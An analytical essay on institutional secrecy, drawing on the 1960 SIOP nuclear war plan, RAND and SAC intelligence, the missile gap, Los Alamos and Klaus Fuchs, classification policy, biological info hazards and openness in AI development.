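Until 1960 the services made separate plans, the arrangement Gentzel criticises. That August the secretary of defense, Thomas Gates, created a joint planning staff to combine them. He put it at SAC's headquarters in Omaha under SAC's commander, Thomas Power. Power staffed it mainly with SAC officers, who used SAC's methods. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, had opposed the idea as an Air Force power play.

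The new staff finished the plan in December. With fifteen minutes' warning, American forces would launch 1,685 weapons at more than 650 aim points. With fourteen hours or more, they would launch the full 3,267, including more than 150 urban areas among the targets. About two-thirds of the aim points were in the Soviet Union and the rest in China, Eastern Europe and other communist countries. The high command had asked for at least a 75% chance of delivering a weapon to each target, but the plan averaged 85%.

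Senior officials noticed the excess at once. The National Security Archive's *U.S. Nuclear War Plans A "Hazard to Ourselves"* (2004) reports that the plan would have used three 80-kiloton weapons on a Russian city the size of Nagasaki, though a single bomb of about 20 kilotons had devastated Nagasaki itself. Burke pointed out that the wrecked facilities at Hiroshima would not have counted as sufficiently damaged. The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan put all communist countries on a single target list, including any that stayed out of the war. Gates thought the planners might be assigning too many weapons because they counted only blast damage.

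George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, visited Omaha in November and reported "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing "frightened the devil out of me", and wondered whether SAC should strike each target once instead of ten times. But he had about eight weeks left in office. Gates sent his own concerns to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs on 20 January 1961, the day Kennedy became president.

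Gentzel's claim is about knowledge at the start, so he could fairly answer that Eisenhower learned too late. The Kennedy administration is a harder case for him. Robert McNamara, the new secretary of defense, received a full briefing on the plan and was appalled. He had years to act and a president who agreed with him. General Power was unimpressed by the critics and resolved to continue with the "existing guidance".

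The next version, which took effect in August 1962, had five main options, some of which spared cities at first. It also required a 90% chance of severely damaging nuclear sites, and planners assigned about 80 weapons to greater Moscow.

The White House had looked for a quite different plan, and one of its aides, Carl Kaysen, proposed a small surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could reach America. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum for Kennedy's military adviser Maxwell Taylor, summarises the proposal. According to Rosenberg, the Joint Chiefs apparently received a copy of the study behind it, but the study seems to have played no part in revising the SIOP.

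McNamara had more success limiting the stockpile, because he gained control of the requests for weapons. The Joint Chiefs had been sending these to the Atomic Energy Commission through a military committee, and he had his own office state the requirements instead. The Chiefs' 1961 requests would have doubled the stockpile of about 23,000 weapons by the end of the decade, but it levelled off at about 32,500. Eisenhower had also learned of the excess, but by then he had neither the time nor an easy way to change the plan.

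Admiral Roy Johnson, the joint staff's deputy director from 1961 to 1963, said in a 1980 interview that SAC's people never seemed satisfied with killing a target once, because overkill built up SAC's prestige and justified more forces and a larger budget. His explanation calls for some caution, since he was a Navy man recalling a rival service after almost twenty years. The Navy was also developing Polaris, a missile that submarines could hide at sea, and had an interest in a shorter target list because it would have freed money for other forces.

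An exchange from the late 1950s shows how this rivalry affected the Air Force's response to criticism. In July 1958, Burke (1958) explained his views on future strategy to retired admirals in *Summary of Major Strategic Considerations for the 1960-70 Era*. A copy reached Thomas White, the Air Force chief of staff, the following March. According to the covering note, staff were looking for a quotation to use in reply, perhaps from a dispute in 1949, in which the Navy had condemned the Air Force's "inhuman and indiscriminate bombing" of cities.

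Service rivalry and SAC's control of the joint staff therefore explain the SIOP's survival better than ignorance at the top does. Secrecy still helped SAC by keeping the argument from most of Congress and the public, who might have asked why one city needed 80 bombs. Gentzel proposes better communication inside the government, but the relevant people there had already heard the objections by 1961.

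### What RAND did not know

Gentzel thinks SAC could dismiss RAND's doubts about counterforce too confidently because it kept its intelligence to itself. He cites page 44 of *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), an article by the political scientists Long and Green. The article supports the claim that information failed to reach RAND, but it also suggests that SAC was right on the main point in dispute.

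The United States knew a great deal about where the Soviet bases were, but most RAND strategists thought it did not know, and so considered counterforce impractical. Through a project called Wringer, the United States had questioned more than 300,000 people returning from the Soviet Union, including prisoners of war and German scientists, and had produced maps and drawings of military sites. Aircraft photographed bases from outside the border and sometimes from above. The U-2 spy plane improved the coverage, and from the summer of 1960 satellites could photograph the whole country.

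Soviet bombers were not on alert, and loading them took six to eight hours. Andrew Marshall, one of the few RAND analysts who knew about this, complained in 1960 that colleagues were lecturing Air Force audiences "who know better". He wrote that RAND had sometimes looked like "babes in the woods".

So the withheld information favoured SAC, and secrecy made its critics less effective. Gentzel's general lesson still holds after this correction, because an outsider who gets a basic fact wrong is easy to ignore, even when the rest of the argument is good. Ross (2015), in *Article Review 41*, expects critics to object to how often Long and Green write "likely" or "could have". But the pages he lists come later than the one Gentzel cites, and the evidence on fixed bases in the 1950s is fairly solid.

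Knowing where the bases are does not make a first strike wise, and Long and Green take no position on whether one would have worked at any particular time. RAND had other objections, which did reach the Air Force. The research behind RAND's *Protecting U.S. Power to Strike Back in the 1950's and 1960's* (1956) began in 1951 with questions from the Air Staff, and RAND briefed the first results widely to the Air Staff and various commands. In the 1956 report, RAND warned that a well-planned Soviet surprise attack could leave SAC unable to mount a sizable response. It rejected preemption as a solution because an American government would need time and wide consultation to decide on it, and even a first strike might not destroy the Soviet force. RAND instead recommended some fifty measures, such as better warning and shelters for aircraft, which would cost about 5% of planned spending on SAC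 and its defence.

The 1961 White House study shows why better intelligence did not settle the matter. If an American attack came as a surprise, the study's authors expected two or fewer Soviet intercontinental missiles to survive, along with 30 shorter-range missiles, 45 medium bombers and five missiles at sea. The Soviet reply could still kill up to nine million Americans, or 36 million people if it were aimed at Europe. If Soviet forces were on alert, a reply against cities could kill more than 100 million Americans and Western Europeans.

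### Four agencies and the missile gap

Gentzel uses his joke about four agencies and the Russians to illustrate poor communication, but such disagreement can also be useful. If all the agencies see the same evidence and still differ, a president learns how uncertain the answer is, which a single agreed estimate might hide. The disagreement does harm when each agency withholds the evidence the others need to check its answer.

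Secrecy and honest uncertainty both contributed to the dispute over Soviet missiles between 1959 and 1961. Many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the Democrats made this "missile gap" a theme of the 1960 election. Secret U-2 photographs had already indicated that the Soviet programme was not a crash effort, and satellite pictures later settled the question. Those pictures did not exist in 1959, so sharing intelligence then could not have removed all the uncertainty.

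But secrecy did affect the public debate. According to *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a chapter in a history of American classification, Richard Nixon could not reveal that intelligence from secret flights suggested there was no missile gap. Kennedy won narrowly after promising to close it. When his officials then tried to restrain the nuclear war plans, that promise was one of their political obstacles.

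## Whether the two recommendations work

Gentzel advises groups to debate ideas within a secure community and to define the limits of secrecy. To follow this advice, a group has to decide who can join, what members may tell each other and outsiders, and who may object to a plan.

### The size of the circle

Suppose each member of a group independently has a 1% chance of leaking its secrets. The chance of at least one leak in a group of n people is then 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 10% with 10 members and 63% with 100. But a larger group also finds more mistakes, so the table adds a second made-up figure, an independent 5% chance that each member notices a particular flaw in a plan.

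| Members | Chance that someone notices the flaw | Chance that someone leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

On these numbers, the first few members add the most chance of catching the flaw relative to the risk of a leak. Growing from 30 to 100 members adds about 20 percentage points to the chance of catching the flaw and 37 to the chance of a leak. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak would do, and a leaked recipe for a pathogen would do far more than most leaked war plans. Some people who study catastrophic risks recommend showing a dangerous idea to about three trusted colleagues first, then widening the circle slowly.

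The independence assumption may fail, because leakers may share a political cause, a recruiter or a badly protected computer. In the extreme case where either everyone leaks or nobody does, a group of 100 has the same 1% chance of a leak as a single member. Real groups fall between that extreme and full independence. For a given average risk per person, clustering makes leaks rarer but more damaging, since a second spy can confirm what the first one reported.

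People with the same training also tend to raise the same objections, so a hundred of them may all miss the same flaw, as the Air Force's blast analysts missed fire damage. This favours a small group with varied backgrounds over a large uniform one.

If 100 people are split into ten compartmented teams, the chance that somebody leaks is still 63%, but one leaker exposes only one team's work. The drawback is that members of one team can't check another's work.

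### Los Alamos

General Groves applied compartmentalization across the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, workers learned only what they needed to know, could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, and could not travel between sites without Groves's permission. Groves thought this also made them more efficient, because they would "stick to their knitting". The physicist Leo Szilard, who worked on the project in Chicago, disagreed, and complained in 1942 that withholding information from old friends spoiled even their conversations about subjects they were allowed to discuss.

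The Los Alamos laboratory was a partial exception. Its scientific director, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia where scientists heard about work across the laboratory and could suggest improvements outside their own fields. Admission required a science degree, which excluded most of the enlisted technicians, and Oppenheimer vouched for the senior scientists himself. Groves controlled what information left the laboratory. Information from other sites could come in if it was connected to the laboratory's work, a criterion the physicist Edward Teller found vague.

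The scientists had to bargain for the freedom to object. Groves had planned to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory with scientists as commissioned officers, and Oppenheimer initially accepted this. But according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the scientists he was trying to recruit feared that a chain of command was ill suited to scientific decisions. Rabi and another physicist, Robert Bacher, were among those who resisted. Groves promised to keep the laboratory civilian through 1943, and the Army never took it over. This concession probably mattered as much as the meetings, because including junior people achieves little if they can't contradict a colonel.

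Many of the scientists credited Oppenheimer's openness with helping them succeed. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division, and the physicist Victor Weisskopf praised the free discussion, and Weisskopf thought people needed to know the whole project to be creative. But much of what participants remembered concerned morale. Discussing a smaller coordinating council, Weisskopf said it was important for people to feel they knew what was going on, even if that feeling was an illusion. Groves also thought the colloquia existed mainly to maintain a common purpose. The colloquia may well have helped correct errors too, but the evidence for this is weaker than the laboratory's reputation suggests.

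Goldberg writes in *Groves and the Scientists* (1995) that the scientists designed and made the weapons in less than three years, but their work was one of many critical components. The huge plants that produced the uranium and plutonium operated under Groves's stricter rules. The Manhattan Project is therefore evidence for combining open discussion in one place with compartmentalization elsewhere, but it cannot show that either policy would have worked alone.

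The laboratory's best-known failure was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who arrived with the British delegation in August 1944. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Klaus Fuchs*, he worked on the implosion bomb, attended its first test, and passed information to a Soviet courier, Harry Gold. Nobody identified him as a spy until 1949. A reviewer for the CIA notes that Fuchs had used his scientific brilliance and elite contacts to get into the British atomic programme. A secure community would look for much the same qualities in a new member.

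Estimates of the damage are fairly consistent. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* gives a recent estimate that Fuchs brought the Soviet bomb forward by six months to two years. Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017) reports that Georgy Flerov, a physicist who worked on that bomb, thought spies had saved "maybe one or two years at most". Flerov had an interest in giving Soviet scientists the credit, but his figure is close to the Western one.

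Oppenheimer's openness is harder to blame for this loss. Fuchs had started spying in Britain, before he joined the Manhattan Project. At Los Alamos he worked on implosion, so he would still have had access to the most important secrets under a strict need-to-know rule. The first Soviet bomb was a near-exact copy of the implosion weapon used on Nagasaki.

Openness may have given Fuchs more information about the hydrogen bomb. He attended a conference about it at Los Alamos in 1946, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025), and passed on details of the early work. But American scientists found a workable design only in 1951, when he was in prison, and Soviet scientists later discovered the same idea themselves.

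Like Fuchs, Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old physicist, passed secrets from Los Alamos. The laboratory employed just over 2,200 people by May 1945, so these two alone amount to a leak rate of just under 0.1%, about a tenth of the rate in the example above. That was still enough for a laboratory of that size to lose its main secret. The leaks were not entirely independent, since Gold was a courier for several spies there. This eventually helped investigators, because Fuchs's confession led them to Gold, who led them to others.

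After the war, Fuchs became a senior scientist in Britain's atomic programme. According to *Klaus Fuchs* in the London Review of Books, he told the Russians that Britain was building its own bomb before even the Cabinet knew. Secrecy hid the project from Britain's own ministers but not from the foreign government it was meant to guard against, which is the combination Gentzel most objects to.

### Drawing the limits

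Vague limits suppress harmless discussion because people who don't know exactly what is forbidden avoid anything close to it. *Secrecy*, a history attached to the 1997 report of Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan's commission on government secrecy, gives an example. In February 1950, *Life* magazine published an article about the atomic bomb based entirely on public sources. The magazine's editors complained that conscientious publications were unwilling to present even conclusions they could draw from non-secret literature.

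The executive orders on classification gave officials little guidance about what to keep secret. President Truman's 1951 order protected information in the interest of "national security" but left the term undefined. Clinton's 1995 order defined it as "the national defense or foreign relations of the United States", which is clear enough but excludes very little. By then about 5,300 officials could declare new information secret, and roughly three million other people in government and industry could classify documents by applying earlier decisions.

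A limit can also be clear but far too wide. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain information "born classified", meaning secret from the moment someone thought of it. The government can apply this even to work that private citizens do without its help, and it last did so in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

Oppenheimer suggested a better test when he said in a television interview that the facts about atomic energy were of little use to an enemy but fundamental to understanding policy. For each fact, a group could ask how much it would help an attacker and who needs it to make a decision. The answers change over time. Knowing the size of the stockpile in 1960 would have given Soviet leaders little to act on, but in 1947 they would have been very interested to learn how few bombs there were.

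Even a sensible definition won't work if the people who hold the secrets benefit from ignoring it. The Moynihan commission's strongest example is Venona, the Army's project to decode Soviet intelligence messages, which first revealed espionage at Los Alamos in December 1946. The Army apparently never told Truman. Two historians of the project, Robert Louis Benson and Michael Warner, found no definitive evidence that he was briefed, though they say he may have heard about it without understanding its significance. The CIA did not learn of Venona until 1952, though the Soviet Union had known since 1948 through a spy who worked as an Army cipher clerk.

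The commission's history attributes this partly to agencies treating secrets as assets that they rarely share without getting something in return. The Army also had a good reason for caution, since the messages showed that Soviet agents had thoroughly infiltrated the wartime service that preceded the CIA. That reason did not apply to the president. If he really was not told, Venona is better evidence than the stockpile for Gentzel's claim that secrecy deprived leaders of basic facts. But a clearer definition of what was secret would not have solved this problem, because the Army needed a rule about who must be told a secret, in addition to rules restricting access.

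The engineering professor Arthur Kantrowitz (1989) goes further than Gentzel, arguing in *The Weapon of Openness* that secrecy makes a country's military technology worse over a long peacetime rivalry. He distinguishes ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people protect for prestige, politics or money. In open science, critics can attack a cherished error in journals and public meetings. Inside a secret project, he thinks, the side with more political strength usually wins. SAC's methods for choosing how many bombs to use fit this description well, and the first SIOP survived even though senior officials knew of its excesses.

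Kantrowitz also thinks the damage from secrecy accumulates. An organisation formed in an emergency starts with the habits of open science and can work well in secret for a while, but its people gradually learn to use secrecy to win promotions and fights with other agencies. This would explain why Los Alamos performed better than SAC, but the two differed in many other ways, and Kantrowitz offers few cases of his own. He also admits that researchers like him start with a strong bias towards openness.

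Kantrowitz's doubts concern secret operations that face neither public scrutiny nor a free market, which partly answers the obvious objection that private firms regularly develop products in secret, often very well. Customers refuse to buy a badly designed product once it launches, whereas a nuclear war plan gets no such test until it is too late. The claim about gradual decay is weaker, because the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had worked in secret for many years when it probably discovered an important code-breaking method ahead of academic researchers. Secrecy may therefore do steady harm to an organisation without ruining it.

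His remedy is more useful than his theory of decline. He proposes running cheap, unclassified research programmes separately from the secret ones. For President Reagan's planned missile defence, the military would have kept the designs of decoy warheads secret, while academics openly studied the science of telling decoys from real warheads. The public could then have judged whether the defence was likely to work. This division between secret and open work is more concrete than any limit Gentzel offers, but it requires the basic science to be fairly safe to publish.

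### Biologists and "info hazards"

In biology, the basic science itself is sometimes dangerous. In *Bioinfohazards*, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish give the example of the smallpox genome, which scientists published online before anyone could print DNA cheaply. Someone with enough skill might now use it to rebuild the virus. A group that decides what to share based on today's technology can't take the information back when the technology improves.

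Crawford and her co-authors nevertheless worry about too much secrecy. They write from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good. People there who are interested in biological risks are often told to stay away from the topic unless they are already experts. When someone says "Info hazard!", the conversation ends, and nobody can explain why, because the explanation might be hazardous too. This happens even with information that is already public. They fear that people will move the discussion to less careful forums.

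They also describe a case in which loose talk improved safety. In the early 1970s, a graduate student told others that her laboratory might use a virus to put bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. An outside scientist heard about it and warned her supervisor, Paul Berg, that the virus caused tumours in small animals and could make human cells in culture look like tumour cells. The laboratory had not fully thought through the danger. A secure community limited to that laboratory would probably have missed the warning.

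Later critics inside the movement have made more specific complaints. Senior people disagree about what counts as hazardous, and junior people can't easily learn the rules because even feedback may reveal too much. So junior people defer to senior ones and concentrate on a few approved ideas. Outsiders see the recommendations without the reasoning, such as the one to stockpile high-grade respirators. At $500 each, respirators for 1% of the world's population would cost $40 billion. Advocates can hardly justify that expense without describing the threats that ordinary masks would not stop.

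The critics suggest a written manual, a trusted person to answer questions, and a secure forum with moderators. These are sensible ways to put both of Gentzel's recommendations into practice, though the forum would attract spies. Hazards are also only one reason for withholding information. A grantmaker in the field has acknowledged that much of its own reticence comes from lack of time, relations with donors and concern for its public image, and a list of hazardous topics should not be used to justify silence for those reasons.

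Mirror life is a more encouraging case. It is hypothetical life built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in existing organisms. A group of scientists discussed its dangers privately, then published a warning in December 2024 that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They could examine the threat before drawing attention to it, and other scientists could then check their reasoning. It helped that nobody yet knew how to make such an organism, so the warning was much less useful to an attacker than instructions for an existing virus.

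### Artificial intelligence

In 1989 Kantrowitz listed artificial intelligence among the technologies whose military uses might rival nuclear weapons, and he thought living with them would require much more openness. Bostrom is less sure in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He distinguishes openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and considers the longer-term consequences of openness complex. He is writing about openness to the world, but a company could use similar categories to set limits on what its own staff can see. For example, safety reviewers need to know what a system can do and how their colleagues tested it, but they may not need all of its source code.

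Los Alamos is otherwise a weak guide for AI companies. Groves could set rules for every site and decide who travelled between them, but nobody commands a group of competing private firms, and their employees can leave for a rival. A stolen AI model is also much easier to use than stolen bomb research. Flerov pointed out that the Soviet Union still had to make its own explosives, reactors and plutonium, whatever its spies supplied. A thief who copies a trained model needs computers to run it, but does not have to train it again.
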